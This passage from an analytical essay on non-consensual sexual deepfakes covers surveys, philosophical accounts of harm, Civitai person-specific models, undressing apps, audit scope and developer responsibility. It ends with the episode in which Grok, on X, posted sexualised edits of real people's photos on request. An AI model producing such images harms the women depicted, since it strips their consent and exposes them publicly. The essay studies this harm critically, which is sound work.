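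Sultana and colleagues also found that people blamed women even when they knew the content was fake. If this finding is right, a reliable "AI-generated" label would correct a viewer's false belief without removing the shame the picture brings on the woman.

One participant and a former boyfriend had used an app to generate videos of themselves kissing and hugging, for fun. After she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that they would end her marriage. She was not a usee of the app, because she had agreed to the making of the videos. An assessor who checked only whether the people depicted had consented to the generation would have found no problem with these videos.

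### What a survey can count

Surveys can include people who have never spoken publicly. In May and June 2023, researchers surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov, and 2.2% reported that they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Of all respondents, 1.2% said that someone had made it of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. National figures ranged from 0.7% in Belgium to 3.7% in Australia.

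People can report only what they know about. This can be put as a formula:

reported share = (p × k) + ((1 − p) × e)

Here p is the share of people who have been depicted, k is the proportion of them who know it and say so, and e is the proportion of everyone else who wrongly answer yes. If nobody answers yes by mistake and half of those depicted know and say so, a reported 2.2% means that 4.4% have been depicted. If only one in ten know and say so, the true figure is 22%. The survey doesn't measure k, so we can't use it to determine which figure is nearer the truth.

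The answers weakly suggest that k is low. Someone has to make a deepfake before anyone can post it, so the share of people depicted must be at least as large as the share whose deepfake somebody posted. It should be a good deal larger if many people made deepfakes and kept them to themselves. Yet about the same share of respondents reported that someone had made a deepfake of them as reported that someone had posted one. This may be because few deepfakes stay private, but it seems more likely that people learn a deepfake exists when somebody shares it or threatens to.

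This may also help explain why men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made deepfake pornography of them (1.6% against 0.7%). Yet women make up about 99% of the people in deepfake pornography online, according to an estimate that Flynn and colleagues cite in the interview study described below. Blackmailers have to tell their victims, and some earlier research suggests that men are more often the victims of sexual extortion. But a man who makes a video of a woman for his own gratification has no reason to tell her. A survey could therefore wrongly suggest that men are depicted more often than women, even if every respondent answered honestly.

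Other errors reduce the figure further. The researchers asked about deepfakes only if respondents had first reported a digitally altered image and then said that it was a video. They did not count faked nude photographs, which are much easier to make than videos. They also excluded anything that happened before the respondent turned 18 and any video whose subject was unsure whether it was a deepfake. Some victims may also have declined to take part or to answer.

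Overcounting also matters because the numbers are so small. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, they alone would account for almost half of the 2.2%. The researchers removed bots and people who answered too fast, but those checks can't catch everyone. A respondent may also have received a threat from somebody who had no video.

Asking people whether they have made sexual deepfakes avoids relying on the people depicted, who may not know the images exist. In the same survey, 1.0% of respondents admitted creating deepfake pornography. That figure depends on their honesty and doesn't show how many people each creator depicted.

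Later estimates vary widely. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, cite studies in which between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults reported being victims. Among young people, one survey found 6% and another 36%. Differences in method explain some of this variation, and tools have also become much easier to use since 2023. All such surveys can miss victims who are unaware of the images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes a multinational survey covering real as well as fake images, in which almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of abuse. The researchers thought the true rates might be even higher, because some victims don't know that anyone has taken, made or shared an image of them.

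### How people judge a video they would never see

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 US adults to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them and that they did not know the video existed. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The researchers varied who made the video in these scenarios (an intimate partner or a stranger), what it showed (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something), and why it was made (to harm the respondent, for entertainment or for sexual pleasure). Each respondent saw three of the 18 possible combinations, chosen at random, and for each one rated five actions from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable". For each action, the table gives the median, across the 18 scenarios, of the share of respondents who called it somewhat or totally unacceptable.

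| Action | Called unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Creating the video | 89.5% |
| Sharing it privately | 94.4% |
| Sharing it publicly | 94.4% |
| Resharing it after receiving it | 94.2% |
| Seeking it out | 52.8% |

Sexual videos drew the most opposition. Even in the mildest sexual scenario, in which a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, 82% called creating it unacceptable, compared with 32% when a partner made a video of them playing a sport for entertainment. Respondents were more tolerant of partners than of strangers, unless the partner meant to harm them. Men were more accepting of creating the videos than other respondents were.

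Lack of consent was the most common reason for calling the creation of a deepfake unacceptable. Of the 154 respondents who considered a sexual video made by a partner, 116 found it totally acceptable for a couple to agree to make real intimate images together. None of them found it totally acceptable for a partner to make a synthetic one without asking.

Respondents judged seeking out a video more harshly when it was sexual, but they still found it more acceptable than making one. Brigham and colleagues asked for reasons only about creation, so their data don't explain this difference. Perhaps respondents thought that one more viewer adds little once a video is in circulation. If so, they underestimated the collective effect of viewers, whose demand gives people a reason to make more videos.

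The survey measured disapproval rather than harm, and respondents had to read about a video in order to imagine not knowing about it. The sample was also American and recruited online. Still, most respondents objected to a sexual deepfake of themselves even on the assumption that they would never hear of it. Some did not, including one who thought a sexual video made by a partner was acceptable as long as nobody shared it.

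Other experiments suggest that people's sympathy depends on who the usee is. In *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, participants judged deepfakes more leniently when the victim was a celebrity or a man, and when the maker kept the images for himself. The ten-country survey found hardly any such leniency towards deepfakes of celebrities. When respondents rated whether an act should be a crime on a five-point scale, the gap between celebrities and ordinary people was about 0.03 points. People also seem to have less sympathy for the performer whose body someone reuses. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, 321 participants blamed a victim whose body had been used more than one whose face had, and expected her to suffer less harm. The performer may also be less likely to find out, because fewer people would recognise her and tell her.

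### If harm has to be experienced

Most people's disapproval does not settle whether the unaware usee is harmed. On one view, something harms a person only if it makes their experience worse. A woman who does not know about a deepfake of herself feels nothing because of it, so by this standard she is unharmed until she discovers it. An assessor who took this view would count people who had found out and measure their distress.

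Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes and ten perpetrators in June 2024. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame, much as victims of leaked real images do, but they also had to prove that the pictures were fake. One man sent a woman fabricated images of herself, insisted they were real and told her that nobody else would be able to tell the difference.

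Victims can also be only partly aware of what was done to them. Kim, another of the victims, said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". She knew enough to be afraid but could not find out what existed or who had seen it. People in her position are already suffering, even though they could not answer a questionnaire about what had happened to them.

The experience view can also count as harmed some people who do not know about the deepfake. Somebody had put Taylor's face on a fake OnlyFans page. When she told her manager that the page was fake, she learned that he had thought it was her side job. If he had fired her over it without giving the reason, she would have felt the loss of her job without knowing the cause. An assessor who interviews only people who know they are victims will therefore miss those who are affected but unaware.

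On this view, a deepfake that has no effect on its subject's life does no harm. If harm begins with discovery, a company that runs a generator could also improve its record by making deepfakes harder for their subjects to find, and a friend who warned a woman about a video would set off the harm.

Thomas Nagel rejected the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you in "Death" (1970), an essay on how death can be bad for someone who no longer exists to experience it. If the idea were true, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as they were polite to his face. He argued that betrayal is bad whether or not we discover it, and that this is why discovering it makes us unhappy. In the same way, a woman who finds a year-old deepfake of herself is upset about what someone did a year ago.

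A defender of the experience view has two replies. First, betrayals usually come out or change how people treat us, so we may have learned to dread even the rare one that does neither. Second, a woman's anger when she finds out might show that someone wronged her a year ago without showing that her life had been going worse in the meantime. The second reply is better, but anyone who gives it must accept that something morally important had already happened to her, and an assessor could reasonably want to record that too.

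### If harm is a setback to interests

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health, money and reputation. He held that lies can harm someone's reputation even if they spread far away and the person never hears of them. On this view, a usee is harmed as soon as people think less of her because of a deepfake.

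Whether she is harmed earlier, when only the maker has seen the video, depends on what her interests include. If she has an interest in nobody making sexual images of her without her agreement, making the video sets that interest back. The responses to Brigham and colleagues suggest that most people want nobody to do this without their agreement, but wanting something does not always create an interest in it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting an ill stranger and hoping that he recovers. If he does and you never hear of it, your life doesn't seem to have gone any better. The video differs from the stranger's recovery because it is about her, but Parfit's example shows that we still need an argument that she has this interest.

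de Ruiter (2021) gives one kind of argument in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. Because our image and voice are so closely tied to our identity, de Ruiter thinks we should have a basic moral right to protection against manipulation of realistic digital versions of them. A deepfake violates it by presenting people in ways that disregard their will and their sense of who they are. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2023 that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in the eyes of others.

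Neither argument requires the person depicted to know about the deepfake. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick objects that both arguments explain what is wrong with distributing a deepfake but not with making one. A person's social identity does not change if only the maker sees the video. Story and Jenkins accept this, and do not find it obvious that someone who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong. An assessor who followed them would count harm from the first time someone other than the maker saw the video.

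### Private deepfakes and private fantasies

In 2020, Carl Öhman constructed a case to test intuitions about making a deepfake without sharing it. A man uses photos that a woman has put online to create a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that neither she nor anyone else can ever see the video or learn of it. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man is doing something wrong.

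But most people don't condemn a man who only imagines the same scene. Both the fantasy and the deepfake start from the woman's publicly visible appearance, both happen without her consent, and in Öhman's case both stay private. He calls this the pervert's dilemma. If making the deepfake is wrong and having the fantasy is not, they must differ in some relevant way, but the difference is hard to identify. One of Brigham and colleagues' respondents had the same difficulty. This person disliked the idea of a stranger making a sexual video but remarked that nobody could stop the stranger from fantasising, writing the fantasy down or drawing it.

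Öhman's solution is that we can't see a difference between the two acts if we look at them in isolation. In his view, deepfake pornography is part of a wider system that degrades women, and we can see that it is wrong only in that context. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) also stresses domination, which Rini and Cohen think is aimed at particular women.

Kirkpatrick agrees that gender oppression explains why many deepfakes are so serious, but not that it explains what is wrong with making one. He thinks most people would say that the maker had also wronged the person depicted if that person were a rich, white, heterosexual man. This is an effective reply to the claim that gender oppression is the whole explanation. But the wrong may still be greater when the victim is a woman, and an assessor would need to know whether it is when deciding how much weight to give a case.

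A more practical difference is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is a file that can leak or that its maker can later decide to share. Öhman stipulates that this won't happen, but no real generator guarantees it. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, apparently based on the same Australian interviews, all ten perpetrators had both made and shared images, often in private chat groups with friends. Interviews with ten volunteers can't establish how often private deepfakes spread, but they do show how a usee might remain unaware of images that a dozen people have seen. One perpetrator told Flynn and colleagues that he and others had assumed the images would never get back to the woman.

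Even someone who believes that harm must be experienced has a reason to record a deepfake when it is made, because it creates a risk. An assessor can estimate the expected harm by multiplying the probability that the file leaks by how bad that would be. If each of 1,000 people faces a one-in-fifty chance of a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 20, and it would be reckless to wait until they happened before counting anything.

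### If a wrong needs no harm

Kirkpatrick thinks the maker in Öhman's case wrongs the woman without harming her. Philosophers have long discussed such harmless wrongs. A trespasser who walks through your house while you are out, breaks nothing and is never discovered still wrongs you, because it was up to you to decide who could come in. Similarly, Kirkpatrick argues, people have an interest in deciding what others do with their face, body and voice. He calls it "algorithmic conscription" when someone's features are used as raw material for a performance they never agreed to give.

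Kirkpatrick supports this with an analogy. Suppose you owe a man £50 and mean to pay him, but he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for that sum. The cheque states the correct amount and he gets only what you owed him, but he has taken a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick compares this to recreating a scene from an actor's real pornographic film with a body double and the actor's face. The fake reveals nothing new about the actor, who made the original willingly, but the actor never agreed to this performance. Labelling a deepfake as fake therefore does not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not.

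Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions about private deepfakes are weaker than those about other harmless wrongs, and that the disagreement may be a stalemate. He offers his account mainly to people who already think the maker does something wrong. His view also depends heavily on a difference between drawing someone and generating them. He says that a drawing interprets a person, while a deepfake uses the person's own features to manufacture their presence. That seems right for a cartoon, but less clear for a convincing fake photograph painted by hand.

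This view is attractive for harm assessment mainly because the usee counts from the moment of creation, whatever happens afterwards. Its main drawback is that it also covers a harmless clip of a friend playing tennis if nobody asked the friend. Most of Brigham and colleagues' respondents would not object to such a clip from a partner. An assessor who counts every unauthorised depiction therefore needs a separate measure of how serious each one is, so that large numbers of harmless clips don't obscure the pornography.

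The choice between these views can greatly change the result. Suppose users make sexual deepfakes of 1,000 people without their consent. They show the deepfakes of 200 of these people to someone else, and 20 of the 1,000 find out. Counting from creation gives 1,000 usees, counting from the first outside viewer gives 200, and counting from discovery gives 20, plus anyone who has suffered consequences without knowing why. A company can get the first number from its generator's records, but the second requires tracing the files and the third requires asking people.

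It makes most sense to count people as harmed when the deepfake is created, and to record distribution and discovery as making the harm worse. The number is then available early enough to act on, and a company can't reduce it by keeping usees uninformed. Anyone who found such a video in a company's records would still have to decide whether to tell the woman in it. Telling her would cause the distress that celebrities described in Twomey and colleagues' work, and she may gain little from knowing if the only copy has already been destroyed. If copies are circulating, she needs to know so that she can ask for their removal or explain them to an employer who has seen one.

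## Models made to depict one person, undressing apps, and how far an audit should reach

An assessor usually needs a company's records to count usees from the moment someone depicts them. Person-specific models are an exception because many of their makers publish them on public sharing sites, where they are often labeled with the depicted person's name and a download count. Researchers can therefore learn whom the makers targeted without generating or viewing any pictures.

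*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used these listings to measure how common the models had become. The researchers first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators and add-ons for them. An initial check suggested that almost all of these models produced photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers treated the tag as the sign of a deepfake model. They found 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were add-ons called low-rank adapters (LoRAs). Some makers reported using as few as 20 photos, and according to one tutorial, a maker could finish an add-on in 15 minutes.

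The tag depends on uploaders, who may leave it off or apply it wrongly. The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds, for variants of two general image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out copies and models with very few downloads, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged which targeted a real person. They found 2,081, which made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. In December 2024, only four months after Flux came out, 44% of the Flux add-ons they examined on Civitai depicted real people.

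About 96% of the 2,081 models depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a group. Most of the subjects worked in film and television (46) or music (25), but 14 worked in pornography and 13 were internet personalities. Uploaders applied the label "celebrity", and some subjects were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

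It is harder to tell how many of the models people used for pornography. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 77 "nude". Civitai's rules at the time forbade sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly forbid models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the models, and they could not see what other people made on their own computers.

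### A usee before there is a picture

The maker of a person-specific model has singled out one woman by the time he finishes collecting photos of her for training, whereas a company releasing a general image generator has not yet singled anyone out. The person-specific model would not exist without her, so unless she consented, she is a usee as soon as it is trained, even if nobody has yet used it to generate a picture.

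Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any of the model descriptions they examined. Some subjects may still have consented, but it is hard to believe that many famous women did and no uploader mentioned it.

Training a model to depict a woman may already harm her, even though the model shows nothing until someone uses it. If someone copies a house key without asking, the owner has a complaint even if the person who copied it never opens the door, and a much more serious one if he does. The makers of these models also distribute them, and the celebrity models on Civitai were downloaded about 430 times each on average. An assessor can record the woman as a usee from the time of training and record each later depiction as a more serious harm.

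Her position also differs from that of someone in a single fake picture. Even if she gets one picture removed, anyone with the model file can make another. Removing the file from the sharing site does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### What undressing sites ask about consent

An undressing site turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It has no particular usee until a user uploads a photo, and the usee can be anyone the user has a picture of.

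Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024. They found candidates in lists from NGOs and in articles ranking the most popular sites. They used the application walkthrough method, in which researchers go through a product step by step, from the landing page to closing an account, and record what a customer would see. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely. The team uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to send such operators anyone's picture, even a celebrity's or their own. Their findings therefore concern what the sites advertised, which may differ from what they delivered.

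Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Ten had terms of service requiring the consent of the person in the photo. Seven of those ten also mentioned consent where users would likely see it, such as in a notice before generation, but none of the 20 checked that consent had been given. Only seven of the 20 required the person in the photo to be an adult, and they stated this only in their terms of service.

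Asking the user to confirm consent protects the person in the photo no better than the attestation OpenAI introduced for Sora. The user's confirmation is also less believable here, since nine of the sites offered to show the person in a sexual act. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a site with honest intentions could copy the checks that pornography companies use for performers, which involve identity documents, biometric matching and manual review of uploads. Consenting people would have to trust the site with sensitive documents, but people who wanted no involvement would not have to do anything.

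*There Are No Limits!* (Williams, 2025) studied the features, marketing and policies of 29 undressing apps. According to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025), Williams started with 101 candidates and removed those that were defunct, duplicated, in Russian or not mainly for making NSII. For ethical and legal reasons, she also removed apps that did not require users or subjects to be adults. This probably made her sample look more careful than the market as a whole, since few of the sites in the earlier study required the person in the photo to be an adult.

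All 29 apps could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Given a photo of a man, the others produced a body with female sex characteristics. Almost half the apps had some procedure for requesting removal of content, but a woman could use it only if she knew which app had produced the image. All but one had a privacy policy, and Bernard reports that these policies typically promised to delete users' images after a limited time or once the users had downloaded them. Deletion removes one copy of the image, but it also destroys the record that the woman or an auditor would need.

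### How the sites earn money

All 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined were businesses, and most sold subscriptions. Among the 19 that used automated tools, the cheapest plans cost 31 cents per image on average, and the lowest price was six cents. Eight sites offered free nudes but blurred or watermarked them so that users would pay for a clean version. At least 16 accepted cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

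The operators also paid other people to find customers. Eight sites had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms gave affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from the customers they brought in. In Williams's sample, about two-thirds of the apps gave users discounts or credits for recruiting others, and 26 offered a free trial or a free tier. Each new customer may add several new usees, who don't have to sign up or agree.

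Five of the 20 sites also sold access to their software to other businesses, which could resell it under their own names. An auditor who examined one of these resellers might find a website and a payment page but no model, because the supplier's software generates the images.

### Beyond the mainstream generators

Ding and Suresh (2025) argue in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that efforts to govern generated images largely miss such tools. The title refers to open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 undressing programs that let people without technical skills make sexual images of others. Ding and Suresh compared these tools with the safeguards described in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

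Many of those safeguards show viewers that an image is artificial. This helps against fake news footage, but a sexual image can hurt the woman in it even if everyone knows it is fake, as the interviews in Bangladesh also suggested. Other safeguards work better for images of children than of adults. Software can compare a picture with a database of known child abuse images, all of which are illegal, but it can't determine from a picture whether an adult consented. The safeguards aimed at sexual images of adults include blocking words in prompts and testing whether people can get round the block. These depend on the user typing a prompt, whereas an undressing tool may need only a photo. They also depend on the developer wanting to prevent the abuse, which is implausible when the product was built for it.

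This argument is convincing for single-purpose tools, but the line between mainstream and malicious technology is less clear than the title suggests. The person-specific models in *Deepfakes on Demand* were variants of popular general generators. Gibson and colleagues found that many undressing sites also claimed to use open-source models. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports a test of 155 face-swapping apps, which their makers advertise as harmless fun. Researchers made fake nudes with 109 of them. An audit that covered only dedicated undressing apps would miss all of these.

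*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to identify a wider set of technologies, in 11 categories. Three help people create the images: training datasets, models, and the websites or apps through which people use them. Distribution channels spread the images. Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools and images. Developer platforms such as Hugging Face, along with cloud and sign-in services, keep the tools running, and payment processors let the operators earn money. The paper cites an audit of 85 undressing sites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-in for 53.

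Undressing apps advertise that they use AI but do not name the model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces the apps to particular generators. Without that information, an auditor can't tell a developer how many undressing apps depend on its models.

It is also unclear how much a ban on one site achieves. In spring 2025, after pressure from payment processors and new regulation, Civitai banned models of real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, whose rules already required the consent of anyone depicted. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Still, the 5,000 copies are only about a seventh of the number *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of the models harder to find.

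In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) examined whether Civitai's ban pushed activity to an anonymous web forum. They found a brief rise in mentions of models, add-ons and similar resources in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban may have caused it. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with levels before it.

The same study shows how easily research on an ecosystem can leave out usees. It acknowledges in a footnote that targeted people could count as primary stakeholders, but excludes them because they do not take part in sharing the tools. That is reasonable for a study of how tools circulate, but an audit that used the same list of stakeholders would reproduce the absence that Baumer and Brubaker described.

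### Three audit scopes

An auditor could examine one model, one product built on it, or the whole chain of companies and people that supports such products.

| Audit scope | Usees it can detect | Usees it misses | Who could be held to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The subject of a person-specific model; for a general generator, people it can depict from a name | People depicted with modified versions | The developer, or whoever made the person-specific model |
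| One product | People in users' photos and prompts, if the operator keeps records and shares them | People depicted with the same model through other products | The operator, if anyone can identify it |
| Whole supply chain | People named in public models or shown on public sites, across many products | People in private uploads and private files | Developers, hosting sites, app stores, payment companies and others, each for its own part |

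A wider audit can miss people whom a narrower one would find. Suppose a man uploads his neighbour's photo to an undressing site and keeps the result. The neighbour leaves no trace in the underlying model. An auditor with access to the site's records could find her if the site had not yet deleted the photo. An auditor of the whole supply chain might identify the site's hosting company, its payment processor and the model it runs on without finding her.

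Accountability also works differently at each scope. The operator of a mainstream generator is identifiable and has a reputation to protect, so an auditor can give it a finding and check later whether it responded. The operator of an undressing site may be anonymous and has little reason to cooperate. Other companies in the chain are easier to reach, but a general finding that everyone contributed gives none of them a specific task. An auditor helps more by telling a payment company which undressing sites it serves, or an app store which undressing apps it lists.

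App stores do seem to respond. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that undressing apps were still easy to find in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but that the same search terms no longer brought them up by June. ISD took this as evidence that both companies had acted. The searches measured how easily new customers could find the apps, so they provide little information about people who had already installed one.

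Product audits are the best starting point for companies that keep records, because those records are the most direct evidence about the people depicted. These audits cover more when one company owns the model, the product and the network where the images spread, as with Grok on X. For sites whose operators won't cooperate, a supply chain audit is more likely to lead to action, although it will reveal less about who the usees are.

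### Models, downloads, images and people

A count of models overstates the number of usees if several models depict the same person. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 adapters on the forum for 141 women. At that ratio, the 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai would depict about 31,000 people, but the true number could be much lower because the most popular celebrities probably have many models each. The count also leaves out unpublished models and everyone depicted by undressing sites, which don't need a separate model for each person.

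Download counts show how widely models of a person have spread, but not how many pictures people have made with them. People never use some of the files they download, but a single download can lead to thousands of pictures. The counts also give most weight to famous people. The 100 most popular celebrity models on Civitai made up 0.3% of the total and had almost 10% of the downloads, while a model of an unknown woman might be downloaded once, by the only person who wants to use it against her.

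Downloads of whole apps are an even looser measure. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could at least partly undress women. According to Ding and colleagues, people had downloaded them more than 705 million times. Many of those people may never have used the apps to undress anyone, while others may have done so to many women they know.

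Image counts measure the volume of abuse but can make a small group of usees look like a large one. Ding and Suresh cite 35,545 images depicting 26 members of the US Congress, which is almost 1,400 images per person. At the lowest price Gibson and colleagues found, $60 would buy 1,000 images, which could show one woman or 1,000. Researchers also can't count images that their makers never share.

The number of distinct people depicted is the figure that matters most for usees, and it is the hardest to obtain. Files depicting celebrities often include their names, but to tell whether two anonymous pictures show the same private person, an auditor would probably need face recognition, and might end up with a database of victims' faces, which should not exist. Someone in a single picture also counts the same as a politician in more than a thousand, and the figure is likely to omit performers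 whose bodies appear under other people's faces. Where auditors can count people safely, they should also report how many images there are of each person.

### Can a developer answer for later changes?

Developers can object that they do not control what other people do to their models. This objection is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. The developer never sees the photos a stranger uses to train an add-on and can't recall the model. Users can also switch off its filters. Even Hawkins and colleagues, who want developers to do more, accept that safeguards are limited because models are easy to train further after release.

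Kamachee and colleagues reply that developers can foresee this misuse and that their choices before release affect how easy it is. The release of Stable Diffusion without effective safeguards in 2022 led to a surge in sexual deepfakes. A company that released a realistic video generator three years later had every reason to expect the same. It could remove sexual material from the training data, train away the model's ability to produce it, or release the model in stages and watch how people used it.

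Stable Diffusion offers some evidence that a developer's choice of training data matters. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the first version on web images that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for the second. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 variants of the first version tagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, but only 186 of the second.

Filtering does not explain the whole difference, because people made far fewer variants of any kind from the second version. The first version had 49 sexual variants for every 100 other variants, and the second had 20, a fall of about 60%. But some users said they had abandoned the second version because it could not produce sexual content, so the filter may have partly caused its unpopularity. Changes in the model's design may also have contributed. The comparison covers sexual content in general, much of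 which does not depict real people.

A determined user can still teach a filtered model what the developer removed. Before release, developers could measure how much work this takes by retraining the model themselves and seeing how soon the ability returns. Kamachee and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten popular open-weight video generators and found no developer that reported such a test. A benchmark that tests only the released version would not show how easily a user could restore the ability either.

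People move to better models when they appear. Flux became a popular basis for person-specific models within months of its release, even though people could still use Stable Diffusion. This weakens another reply to developers' critics, that older, unfiltered models will remain available whatever a new developer does.

It therefore seems fair to hold developers responsible for abuse that becomes possible after easy and predictable changes, if they could reasonably have made those changes harder. They should not be held responsible for every picture that someone can make with enough skill and effort. This standard works better for sexual images than for other depictions. Removing pornography from the training data does not stop a user from teaching a model a woman's face and generating a picture of her, fully clothed, taking a bribe. Preventing that before release would mean stopping the model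 from learning new faces, which would also prevent people from making pictures of themselves. In such cases, the person who trained the add-on and the site that hosts it are more responsible than the developer.

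## Grok's undressing of people on X

At the end of 2025, people on X could use the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of strangers, without an undressing app or a person-specific model. Grok had a public account on X, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both made Grok and owned X. xAI therefore could not argue, as developers of open-weight models can, that other people had altered its model where it could not observe them.

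When a user mentions Grok's account in a reply to somebody's post, its answer appears publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people. They could pick a photo someone else had posted and type a short request, and Grok would post the altered version underneath.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) compares the use of Grok on X with the older way of making such images, in which someone had to find a capable tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this. Anyone who made an image through Grok's public account therefore also published it, while someone who uses an undressing site can keep the result private.

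### How the pictures reached the people in them

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to undress her. She assumed the chatbot would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), a Reuters report. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit pictures. She told Reuters she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine".

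Yukari had an X account, so the software had a record of her and a way to reach her, unlike the person in Baumer and Brubaker's photograph. But X only notified her of the requests, and nobody asked her permission before Grok posted the pictures.

Most requests to Grok came from people replying to someone else. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. These figures don't show how many people were notified about a picture of themselves, because people also post photos of others, and X has no reason to notify the person in the photo.

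Few of the people depicted seem to have been famous. In a separate collection of 20,000 images that Grok made in the same week, an AI model recognised public figures in only 6%. Bouchaud also describes teenagers who were users of Grok before they became usees. They had asked it for harmless edits of their own photos, and other users in the same thread then asked it to sexualise them.

### The surge and the restrictions

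Campaigners had warned xAI the previous August that its image generator could easily become an undressing tool. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

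On 2 January, Reuters reviewed the public requests from one ten-minute period and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully at least 21 times and partly seven more times. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected the posts later would have missed many of them.

Musk reacted to some of the pictures with laughing emojis, and xAI replied to reporters, "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over the previous days had been the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

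On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions to stop anyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

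Sexualised images became much less common on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. The second restriction was only just being introduced then, so the first probably explains much of the fall, perhaps along with fading interest.

Neither change covered Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. A picture made there does not appear under the original photo, so the person it shows is less likely to find out about it. Ding and colleagues note that people have also used Telegram group chats to help one another make such images with Grok.

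### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both restrictions were in place. They had asked X for access in late 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data to study the risks of large platforms, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts that opened the page of Grok's replies at random times of day and saved the newest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. This gave them a roughly random sample of Grok's public activity. They acknowledge that the method probably broke X's rules.

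Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

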